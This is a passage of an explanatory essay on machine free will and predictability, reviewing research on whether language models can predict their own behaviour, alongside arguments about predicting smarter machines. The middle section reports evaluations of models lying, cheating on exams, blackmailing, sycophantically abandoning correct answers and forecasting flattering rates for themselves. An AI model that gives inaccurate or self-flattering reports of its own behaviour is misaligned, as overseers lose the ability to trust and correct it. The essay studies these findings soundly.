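John McCarthy, another founder of the field, thought a robot would need some such model to act sensibly. In 1969 he and Patrick Hayes proposed a way to say what a deterministic machine *can* do. They imagined cutting the wires that carry the machine's output and sending other signals along them. By their definition, the machine can bring about a result if some series of these signals would. The chess program can make any of its thirty legal moves in this sense, even though its formula selects only one.

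McCarthy's *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, written in the early 2000s, divides choosing into two stages. The machine first lists its possible actions and works out their consequences, using a theory that treats the choice as open. A deterministic procedure then picks one. McCarthy thought the sense of freedom arises because the machine can inspect the list. The machine could correctly report, "I can, but I won't." It would know what it will do and still regard the alternatives as open to it, so its sense of freedom wouldn't depend on ignorance.

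*A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (Blum and Blum, 2022) describes a machine that feels free while it deliberates. In this Conscious Turing Machine, many processors compete to place an item in a small short-term memory, and the machine broadcasts the winning item to all of them. Blum and Blum count an item as a conscious thought once every processor has received it. In a chess game, the winning item may be the thought that several moves are possible and the choice deserves care. Other processors then suggest moves and work out the consequences. Until the machine settles on a move, it knows it can make whichever one it judges best. It is also unaware of most of what its processors do, so a decision may seem to come from nowhere, though the machine knows it came from inside itself.

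Blum and Blum define free will as the ability to violate physics, and conclude that no animal or machine has it. They define the feeling of free will as the conscious thinking that goes on while the machine compares its options. Their conclusions follow largely from these definitions. No compatibilist would accept the definition of free will, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, whom they quote with approval, says that decisions based on conscious and unimpeded deliberation are "genuinely free". Whether the machine would feel anything depends on whether broadcasting a thought to every processor makes it conscious, which is a much larger question. But the account does explain how a deterministic machine could come to believe that it is free, and it emphasises the recognition of options. Blum and Blum reject Lloyd's view that unpredictability produces the feeling of free will.

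### Lloyd's test

Lloyd proposes four questions for people or machines to ask themselves.

1. Do I make decisions?
2. Do I make them by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

He thinks that anyone who answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to believe that they have free will. He says that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying.

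A thermostat makes decisions in Lloyd's broad sense, but it has only two internal states and can't model anything, so it fails the test. Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system could pass. It decides which programs run and how much memory they get, including its own share, and it could simulate other computers if it had enough memory. Lloyd invents a conversation in which a user asks the operating system whether it knows its decisions beforehand, and it replies that it has to run its algorithms to find out. It crashes when the user asks whether it makes its decisions of its own free will.

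The fourth question could be about all of one's decisions or only some of them. Lloyd's proofs show at most that certain deciders can't predict all their decisions, so a decider that answers yes isn't necessarily lying. An operating system that gives four programs ten milliseconds each in strict rotation can correctly predict its next hundred decisions, provided nobody starts or stops a program. The system could pass or fail the test depending on how it interpreted the question.

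It is also unclear why a machine that passes should believe anything about free will. The invented operating system has the information that it must finish its calculations before it has the results, but so does a calculator with a progress bar. To believe that it is free, the operating system would also need something like McCarthy's list of options and a concept of being free to choose among them, and the four questions don't test for either.

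Lloyd admits that a very simple automaton could be wired to answer yes, yes, yes and no to any four questions. He adds that nobody has to believe it, and that people who cheat on a test they give themselves hurt only themselves. That is reasonable if the test is for private use, but it means an observer learns nothing from the answers alone.

A language model trained on human writing is a harder case, because it can give the wrong answers without cheating. Many people in its training text say that they don't know what they will decide until they have decided, and many say that they have free will. The model can repeat both statements whether or not they are true of it. Researchers can check its answer to the fourth question by asking it to forecast its behaviour and then observing what it does, as in the experiments in the next section. This would show how well the model predicts itself,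 but not whether its statements about free will are connected to that ability. Researchers could instead train a model on text with all discussion of choice and freedom removed, and see whether it ever described itself as free. Removing every trace would be very hard, since ordinary words such as "can" and "could have" express much of the idea.

Finally, an agent may pass the test honestly and still be wrong about its freedom. Lloyd accepts that an incompatibilist can take his results to explain why people have the illusion that nothing determines their decisions. An agent's belief that it is free can also be false for reasons unrelated to determinism. The philosopher John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a room with someone he has longed to see. He is glad to stay and believes that he could leave, but someone has locked the door.

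## How well do today's AI models predict their own behaviour?

Researchers can easily test whether a language model predicts its own decisions. They describe a situation and ask the model what it would do, then put it in that situation in a separate conversation and compare its prediction with what it does. Interpreting a correct prediction is harder. A model that correctly predicts it will answer "4" when asked for two plus two has only shown that it can add, and any other model that can add could have made the same prediction.

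Self-predictions therefore need baselines. A simple one is to predict the most common outcome every time. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80 per cent of the time, someone who always predicts "even" will be right just as often without looking at the sequence. A more demanding baseline is how accurately an outsider with the same evidence can predict the model's behaviour. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a man whose temperature a researcher takes while he sleeps. When he wakes, he reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever, but anyone else who read it could have done the same. A model has privileged access to itself only if it has information that such an outsider would lack.

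### Models trained to predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, made this comparison with models they had trained for the purpose. A typical question gave the model a sentence and asked what the second character of its output would be if it had to complete that sentence. They didn't ask for the whole output, because the model could then have ignored the question and completed the sentence. The model also had to answer without writing anything first, since it could otherwise have written out the completion and read off the second character. They found the right answer by having the model complete the sentence at temperature zero, where the software always picks the continuation the model rates most probable.

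Without special training, the models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common outcome. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model, training it further on 30,000 questions and answers about its own behaviour. On kinds of prompts not in the training set, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

The outside baseline was a second model trained on the same facts about the first. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the result can't be due to one of them being the better forecaster. More examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000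 examples.

The forecasts also changed when the behaviour did. Binder and colleagues trained the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 answers written by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which altered how it responded to other prompts. Although they gave it no new examples of forecasts, its forecasts matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour only 21.7 per cent, so it wasn't just repeating what it had learned about how it used to behave.

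Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", it may internally produce "Fuji" and then pick out the second letter, "u". If so, the model predicts its decision by briefly running it, and should fail when the output is too long to produce internally in one go. As expected, the models couldn't beat the baseline when forecasting the length of their response, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story. They also had no advantage over another model in forecasting whether a user could talk them out of an answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 per cent.

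### What models say they would do

Developers would like to know how often a model lies under pressure or misuses a tool, and asking it would take much less work than testing it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models' answers to such questions are accurate. It used nine evaluations, which covered behaviours including demographic bias, lying, cheating on a graded exam and blackmail. Of the twelve models it counted, six were small or mid-sized. The other six were three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning.

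In their evaluation of sycophancy, for example, a model answers multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, such as law or chemistry. Whenever it is right, a simulated user insists on a different option. Its sycophancy rate for a subject is the fraction of its correct answers that it then abandons. The researchers then ask the model to forecast its rate for each subject, and they calculate the correlation between the forecasts and the actual rates. A correlation of +1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means the forecasts don't help identify the subjects where the model gives in more often. Llama 3.3 70B forecast that it would never give in, which is scored as a correlation of 0.

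The table gives the average correlation over all evaluations and models.

| Information in the question | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Other models asked about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

A model's plain self-report is almost worthless for predicting its behaviour, and its forecasts improve when it sees the exact questions. But a model that sees the questions does just as well when it forecasts what "capable AI agents in general" would do. The generic forecasts scored +0.28 and the self-forecasts +0.24, a difference within the margin of error.

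The +0.35 is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because it comes from averaging several models' forecasts, and averages tend to be more accurate than single forecasts. A fairer test is whether one model's forecasts about itself fit its own behaviour better than they fit other models' behaviour. They did so only slightly, correlating at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models. If the forecasts contained much self-knowledge, the first figure should have been clearly higher.

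Self-knowledge can only help where models differ. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each behaviour is specific to a model. Let $r$ be the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and let $c$ be the highest correlation that anyone could achieve given the noise in the measurements. The model-specific share is then

$$1-\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2.$$

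With $r=0.6$ and $c=0.9$, for example, the share is about 0.56. It was only about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions, because models find the same subjects hard, so the failure of self-report there tells us little. It was about 0.97 for a test in which the model acts as an airline's customer-service agent and a customer presses it to break company policy. Other models' behaviour was no guide in that test, with a correlation of −0.09, so self-knowledge would have been valuable. The correlation was +0.01 for plain self-report and +0.11 for forecasts made with the test material in view.

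Seeing their own track record didn't give models an advantage over another model in predicting their own behaviour either. When a model was given its measured rates in other conditions as examples, its forecasts of its own behaviour reached +0.19. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached +0.28 from the same record.

Models forecast better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description forecast rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. When they could see the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. They also forecast higher exam accuracy for themselves, so the pattern looks like self-flattery rather than general caution. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, which makes it weaker evidence than the analyses they had fixed in advance.

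A model might be able to describe its behaviour accurately but deny it when asked directly. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which respondents reveal only how many items on a list apply to them, not which ones. The six smaller models' answers had a correlation of 0.00 with their behaviour. This is evidence against the explanation that the models were simply hiding embarrassing behaviour, though Blandfort and Pawar concede that they can't fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting.

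The study found no detectable improvement in the frontier models over the smaller ones. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was 0.02 higher for the frontier models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which is wide enough to allow for a modest improvement. Some frontier models never misbehaved in certain tests, so there was no variation to predict.

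### Training a model on its own record

If models lack self-knowledge, developers could try to teach it. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of how often each had answered yes to various kinds of questions. The models became better at predicting how much more readily they endorse something when that means answering "yes" rather than "no". But the training also changed this tendency, by about 27 percentage points in Llama and 5 in Google's Gemma, so the trained Llama's predictions partly described its behaviour before training.

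This is the problem of announced forecasts in another form. Let $M_0$ be the original model and $G(M)$ the model that results from training $M_0$ on a record of $M$'s behaviour. The training has fully succeeded only at a fixed point,

$$G(M)=M,$$

where a model trained on the record still behaves as the record describes. Gemma came close after one round. Nothing guarantees that repeated rounds would bring every model there, but nothing in these results rules it out. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, kept the drift very small by adding a penalty to the training whenever the model's ordinary answers moved away from the original's.

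The training had narrow effects. In all four models, it improved self-reports about demographic bias by more than could be explained by the models becoming more typical, but it did not consistently improve self-reports about sycophancy or exam accuracy. Blandfort and Pawar also tried the same kind of training as Binder and colleagues. Llama's accuracy in predicting properties of single responses rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but the correlation for its self-reports about general tendencies only went from +0.18 to +0.19.

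So the two studies are compatible. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that the network already computes its next response when it reads a prompt, and training only has to connect that information to the forecast. But while answering one question, the model doesn't compute how often it gives in across hundreds of conversations. Similarly, a person can know what she is about to say and have little idea how often she interrupts people.

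### Other tests of predicting behaviour

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report that even without special training, models on average predict themselves better than other models predict them. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time if there were no real advantage ($p=0.021$). The tasks include predicting the fifth word of a response and which side of an ethical dilemma the model will take after long reasoning.

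The other models in this comparison were not trained on the target's behaviour, so the target's advantage may have a simpler explanation than self-knowledge. A model that knows nothing about itself could answer a question about which word it would write by picking the word that seems most natural. It would then match its own behaviour better than a model that tends to pick different words would. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises this problem. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) summarises the 2025 paper as finding that similarity between models largely explained the apparent self-advantage.

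Naphade and colleagues partly address the objection. They asked GPT-5.2 to resolve dilemmas immediately and, separately, to forecast what it would decide after reasoning. The forecasts were closer to its eventual decisions than the immediate answers were, so it wasn't merely reporting its first impulse. But their study of another model, Qwen3-32B, suggests that asking for a forecast makes the model spread its attention more widely over the dilemma. The forecasts may be closer just because the model considers the dilemma more carefully, which wouldn't require any knowledge of itself.

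Karvonen and colleagues compared models' predictions about themselves with those of another model given the same training. They first collected odd behaviours and found out what caused them. Gemma, for instance, misdescribed the output of a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30. They then trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 examples about Qwen to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter a given behaviour, and did the same with examples about Llama. Each model became much better at predicting its own behaviour, but the other model became just as good at predicting it.

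*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) had found an advantage for self-prediction in the same pair of models on the narrower task of predicting whether removing a hint from a question would change the answer. Karvonen and colleagues don't know why the results differ. Privileged access may be fragile, or it may appear only after a model has learned the general pattern of its behaviour. Learning that pattern takes more examples when the behaviours are more varied.

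The strongest recent evidence for self-knowledge comes from explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then had to predict what each would decide about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

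$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent, for example, it closes 4 points of the 20-point gap to perfect accuracy, or 20 per cent. The actual figures ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had made the same decision, even when the other models were stronger.

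Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Generic knowledge of AI systems still probably doesn't explain the positive result, because other models have that knowledge too. But the result concerns decisions about closely similar cases, and a model could explain one decision well yet be unable to predict how often it lies or gives in to pressure.

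### Reports about inner states

Some studies test whether a model can detect what is happening inside it. This is a different ability from forecasting, because a model may detect an internal state without being able to predict what it will do next.

The most striking positive result comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). When a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a text in capital letters and subtracted those for a control text, which left a pattern associated with capitals. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything from which it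 could have inferred the concept.

Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials with the best layer and strength, and Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally replied that it was an accident, but if Lindsey had injected the pattern for "bread" at an earlier point, the model accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that the model uses its earlier activations to judge what it meant to say, which is closer to remembering an intention than to predicting a decision.

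Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the injection experiment shows awareness of inner states, because a model might notice only that something is odd. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's original test, often classified these trials as injections too. Even when the models could answer "the prompt was manipulated", they couldn't reliably tell the two apart. Outsiders have no access to the activations of Lindsey's Claude models, so Singh and colleagues couldn't test whether those models would have passed.

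Song and colleagues found no privileged access to a simpler internal setting, the model's temperature. They asked four models to write a sentence and judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models.

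*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports more favourable results. Its experiments also covered what a model's internal features represent and what happens when researchers replace some of its activations. Models trained to answer these questions about themselves did better than other models trained to answer the same questions about them, even when the other models were more capable. This is some evidence that models can learn to report their inner workings, but a model that does this well may still be unable to predict what it will do tomorrow.

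### Chance in a model's answers

A forecast of a model's behaviour can fail even if the forecaster knows everything about the model, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The network gives every possible token a probability, and separate software draws one. The temperature $T$ determines how far the software favours the likeliest tokens. If a token has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

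$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the probability of A is $0.49/(0.49+0.09)$, or about 0.84. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 1.

At temperature 1, no forecast of this model's single answers can be right more than 70 per cent of the time on average. If a forecaster says A with probability $q$ and can't see the draw, the chance of being right is

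$$0.7q+0.3(1-q)=0.3+0.4q,$$

which is at most 0.7, when $q=1$. A forecaster who tries to imitate the model by saying A 70 per cent of the time is right only 58 per cent of the time. The limit applies equally to the model itself. But anyone who forecasts "A, with probability 70 per cent" can be exactly right about the rate.

The limit also applies only to a predictor who doesn't know the draw. Software usually generates random numbers by applying a fixed formula to a starting number called the seed. Someone who has the model and the seed can work out each answer in advance.

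Chance of this kind doesn't explain the poor self-predictions. Binder and colleagues compared forecasts with answers at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely next token. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict rates of behaviour, and calculated how well a perfect forecaster would have scored given the noise in the measurements. Even when models could see the exact questions, the typical self-forecast achieved only 27 per cent of that score.

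### Differences between runs

At temperature zero, the same prompt should always produce the same answer, but sometimes it doesn't, because rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and stores 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves 100 again. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8 and then adds 100, it gets 100.8 and stores 101.

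Companies process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how the resulting tiny differences can reverse the order of the two most likely tokens when their scores are nearly equal. Each token influences all the later ones, so one reversal can lead to a different answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured fluctuations in token probabilities from this sort of cause and found them roughly 5 to 11 times as large with the less precise of two common 16-bit number formats as with the other.

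*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these fluctuations are significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, when no token is close to certain, and negligible for tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1. They also aren't truly random. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but the user can't control which other requests are in it. In 2025, researchers at the company Thinking Machines Lab published routines that give the same result whatever else is in the batch, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that widely used software has begun to adopt them.

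### Long interactions

Forecasting gets harder as a task gets longer. If a forecaster has a 98 per cent chance of foreseeing each step of a 40-step task, and the errors are independent, the chance of foreseeing all 40 is $0.98^{40}$, or about 45 per cent. The forecaster also has to predict how customers, websites and other programs will respond. In the airline test, which allowed up to 40 steps, models could see the opening situation but not the conversation that followed. Their forecasts may have been poor partly because the customer was hard to predict.

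Questions answered in a single exchange don't have this problem. When models see the exact questions and have to forecast only rates, but still predict themselves no better than they predict AI agents in general, the most likely explanation is that they lack knowledge of themselves.

### Rerunning a copy

None of these failures confirms the proofs that no machine can predict every decision. Those proofs concern a method that must work for all programs, or a machine that reacts to the forecast, and the researchers didn't show the models their forecasts when testing their behaviour. The average behaviour of other models correlated with the model's own behaviour at +0.53. A mathematical limit can't explain why a model fails to predict behaviour that can be estimated this well from other models. Training couldn't overcome such a limit either, but it does reduce these failures, as Llama's rise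 from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent shows.

A predictor with a copy of the model can often avoid these failures. Binder and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both point out that anyone with access to the model could run it instead of asking for a forecast. With the same prompt, the same random seed and routines whose results don't depend on the batch, the copy's answer should match the original's. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that systems with such routines produce outputs identical to the last bit across repeated runs. If the seed is unknown, the predictor can run the copy many times to estimate how often the model gives a particular answer. If the true rate is 30 per cent, 900 runs give an estimate within 3 percentage points about 95 per cent of the time.

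However, the copy has to be run in the right situation. Blandfort and Pawar also ran models on invented scenarios that resembled the tests, and the resulting rates correlated at only +0.14 with the real ones. As with the copy of the chess program, the predictor still has to predict the inputs and get the answer in time.

A model could use the same method on itself if it were allowed to write before forecasting and had a tool for running a copy of itself. It could run the copy in the situation and report what the copy did. Binder and colleagues deliberately stopped their models from writing out an answer before forecasting one of the answer's properties. A forecast made by running a copy would take about as long as the behaviour, so it would be useful only for situations that the model hasn't yet reached. But it would be correct even if the model had no introspective knowledge of what it will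 do.

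## Must a more intelligent machine surprise a less intelligent observer?

An observer who runs a copy of a machine can predict its decisions without being clever. Most observers have no copy, and several writers have argued that a more intelligent machine must surprise them, meaning that they will predict some decision wrongly or fail to predict it in time. "Less intelligent" can mean less skilled, slower or having less memory, and the arguments rely on different meanings.

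### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a short proof that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

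The argument is strongest for an observer who predicts by thinking the problem through. A weak chess player who could work out a champion's every move in advance could win tournaments by playing those moves.

But people can predict decisions without solving the problem themselves. Suppose a machine plans a factory's production and prints each day's schedule the evening before. A clerk who reads the schedule can predict everything the machine will have the factory do, even though he couldn't have drawn it up. By the reasoning of Yampolskiy's proof, the clerk would be as smart as the machine, and he isn't. Yampolskiy could rightly reply that the clerk relies on the machine, but the clerk's predictions still show only that he and the schedule together can do what the machine does.

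It also matters which decisions the observer predicts. A waiter who correctly predicts that a physicist will order tea doesn't thereby know any physics.

Yampolskiy claims only that nobody can predict a superintelligence "precisely and consistently", and allows for forecasts that are better than random. The title of the later journal version, listed in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), refers to predicting "All Actions of a Smarter Agent". An observer who can't predict all of a machine's actions might still miss very few. Suppose the weak chess player foresees each of the champion's moves with 95 per cent probability and otherwise plays a move of his own. On average he foresees 38 moves in a game of 40. But he gets all 40 right only 13 per cent of the time ($0.95^{40}\approx 0.13$), and one bad move can lose a game. He could therefore predict the champion very well and remain a much weaker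 player.

As evidence, Yampolskiy points out that the developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, didn't know which move it would make each turn. They couldn't predict its moves from their own knowledge of chess, but they could have found out what it would do in a given position by running the program.

He also cites Rice's theorem, which generalises the halting problem result. It implies, for example, that no method can determine for every program whether it will ever produce a certain output. The theorem applies to unintelligent programs as much as to intelligent ones. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on predicting AI systems, note that no method can determine for every program whether it will behave like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators.

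### Vingean uncertainty

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has a more careful version of the idea, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, but the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that every writer who imagines a mind greater than their own has this problem.

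*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, adds two conditions that Yampolskiy's proof lacks. The principle applies only to domains too complicated for perfect play, and its chess example is limited to prediction "without machine aid". Under these conditions the factory clerk is no longer a counterexample, because he has the machine's own schedule.

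Vingean uncertainty is the state of an observer who can't foresee a skilled machine's exact actions but is fairly confident about where they will lead. The observer can still assign probabilities to the actions. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of a chess position where Deep Blue has 20 legal moves. An observer who assigns each move a probability of 5 per cent is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of the 20 will occur, but the forecast is almost useless.

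Imagine a second player, RandomBlue, that picks each move at random using the probabilities the observer assigns to Deep Blue's moves. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the observer should draw different conclusions from a surprising move. If Deep Blue makes a move that looked unlikely, the move is probably better than it looked. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably a poor move that came up by chance.

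Surprise isn't always a sign of superior skill, though. According to a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, a machine could be less competent than people and still surprise them, because it searches among options that people find hard to think about. Chess beginners also make moves that no strong player would expect.

A machine may also surprise an observer in one domain but not in another. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't reach out and knock the board over.

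Some hard problems give intelligence no advantage. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a problem "rich" if more computing power leads to better solutions. Guessing a safe's ten-digit code is hard but not rich, because wrong codes give no clue to the right one. A genius with no other information will do no better than anyone else, so the genius's results need not surprise a less intelligent observer.

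### Could the machine use the observer's method?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue differently, starting from self-prediction. They assume that no intelligent system can know for certain how it will decide before it has deliberated. If some method much simpler than the machine could predict its decision with certainty, the machine would be intelligent enough to apply that method to itself and know its decision without deliberating. That contradicts the assumption, so there is no such method. Their concern is whether anyone can establish in advance that an AI system is safe, but the argument would apply to any decision that depends on weighing reasons.

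Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't prove the assumption but defend it as intuitively plausible. The adding machine, which uses a formula to predict the result of its own slow addition, shows that the assumption isn't true of every decision procedure. They could reply that adding numbers isn't deliberation, but they would then have to explain why weighing reasons can never have a shortcut.

The other premise fails when the observer knows something that the machine doesn't. Suppose a machine has to judge who committed a theft, and a sealed envelope in its file contains a signed and convincing confession. The secretary who sealed the envelope can predict the verdict. Her method is simple, but the machine can't use it until it opens the envelope.

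Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that the argument doesn't rule out merely probable predictions. Someone can be fairly sure, without much thought, that he won't have ice cream for dinner. They also concede that a predictor might be more complex than the machine and yet "stupid", although they regard this as speculation. One example is a long table of the machine's recorded answers, which has no intelligence but could be larger than the machine's program. If the machine always gives the same answer to the same question, the table correctly predicts the answer to every question it contains. They suspect a general trade-off between intelligence and predictability, but admit they can't prove it.

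### Frosini's theorem

A theorem in *Does intelligence imply contradiction?*, by the mathematician Frosini (2008), seems to establish such a trade-off for every observer with limited perception. The setting is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each contain 0 or 1 and all change together at each step according to a fixed rule. Frosini defines five terms.

- An **observer** is a function that gives two descriptions of each state of the grid, one of an entity and one of its environment. Each description comes from a finite list, and the list for the entity includes "absent".
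- An **entity** is an unbroken series of moments at which the observer perceives it as present.
- The entity's **intelligence** is the number of these moments minus one.
- An entity is **contradictory** if the observer perceives the same pair of descriptions at two moments but the entity's next perceived state is different.
- An environment is **deterministic** if the same pair of descriptions is always followed by the same description of the environment.

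Frosini measures intelligence by length of life, where survival means staying in whatever game tests the relevant ability. In a puzzle contest, for example, a contestant's lifetime could be the number of puzzles she solves. Frosini gives this definition in reply to the objection that a sequoia outlives a man without being more intelligent.

Let $k$ be the number of possible descriptions of the entity times the number of possible descriptions of the environment. Frosini proves that if an entity has a finite lifetime, a deterministic environment and an intelligence greater than $k$, it must be contradictory. The observer then can't predict it from its present state and surroundings, because the same combination of the two has been followed by two different outcomes.

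Suppose an observer can tell apart 4 states of a delivery robot (absent, waiting, driving and unloading) and 8 states of its surroundings, so $k=4\times 8=32$. Suppose also that the robot is present for 34 moments, which makes its intelligence 33.

1. There are more moments than pairs of descriptions, so at least one pair must occur twice. (This is the pigeonhole principle.) Say that the pairs at moments 5 and 20 are the same.
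2. Suppose the robot is not contradictory. Then its perceived state at moment 21 is the same as at moment 6. Since the environment is deterministic, its description is also the same at both moments.
3. The same reasoning applies to moments 22 and 7, then to 23 and 8, and so on. The robot therefore repeats a cycle of 15 moments forever.
4. But the robot's lifetime is finite, so it must be contradictory.

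The bound is higher than necessary because the robot is never "absent" during its lifetime. Only $3\times 8=24$ pairs can occur, so 25 moments are enough to guarantee a repetition.

But a plain timer also satisfies the theorem. Suppose the same observer watches a timer that runs for 40 steps in an unchanging room and then disappears from view. The timer's intelligence is 39, which is more than 32. The observer perceives "timer running, room unchanged" 40 times. The timer is still running after the first 39 times and absent after the 40th, so the timer is contradictory.

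Now suppose the timer has a display that the observer can read. The observer then has 41 descriptions of the timer, one for each of the 40 numbers and one for "absent". No pair occurs twice, so the timer is no longer contradictory. The timer runs as before, and only the observer has changed. An observer who kept count would do equally well, but Frosini's observer describes each moment without remembering earlier ones, unless the grid contains a record of them. The theorem is therefore about the observer's discernment and memory. *The Ammann Hypothesis* gives another example. Nobody would call its two-state random machine intelligent, but predicting it exactly from its output alone takes infinitely many states.

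The theorem also guarantees very little surprise. An observer who always predicts that the timer will keep running is right 39 times out of 40. A machine may behave regularly until it stops, and contradict the observer's predictions only then. A machine that repeated a cycle forever would be completely predictable and, on Frosini's measure, have unlimited intelligence. Frosini excludes such machines because real mechanisms break down and living things die.

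Frosini anticipates a similar objection about a pendulum that never stops swinging. He answers that a human observer can imagine stopping or destroying the pendulum, and that it has no intelligence because it doesn't survive this imagined test. The same would be true of the timer. This is a sensible account of how people judge intelligence, but the proof doesn't use it. If we have to choose the right test to exclude pendulums and timers, the connection with intelligence comes from that choice.

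Frosini's computer experiments have a similar weakness. In one, 1,000 players had 20 meetings each. At every meeting, each side either cooperated or didn't, and players had a small chance of changing their behaviour beforehand. In all 100 runs, the winner had changed at least once. Varying one's behaviour can clearly help, but these winners weren't intelligent and had changed at random. Roughly half the players never changed, so in any run those players could only end up with one of two totals, and some of the others did better by changing at lucky moments.

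In another experiment, which does involve knowledge, a player must say before ten cards are turned over whether each card after the first will be higher or lower than the one before. No fixed list of guesses is entirely correct for more than 50,521 of the 3,628,800 possible orders of the cards. A player who does better must vary the guesses, and an observer who can't see the cards won't know why they vary. If the player does this by peeking at the cards, an observer who also peeks can predict every guess.

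### Legg's theorem

Suppose an observer sees only a machine's output, a sequence of 0s and 1s, and has to guess each digit before it appears. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) studies this case. In the paper, the observer can be any program that always produces a guess, and it has unlimited time and memory. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

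Every such observer fails on some computable sequence. If $p$ is the observer's program, the sequence is defined by

$$x_{n+1}=1-p(x_1x_2\ldots x_n),$$

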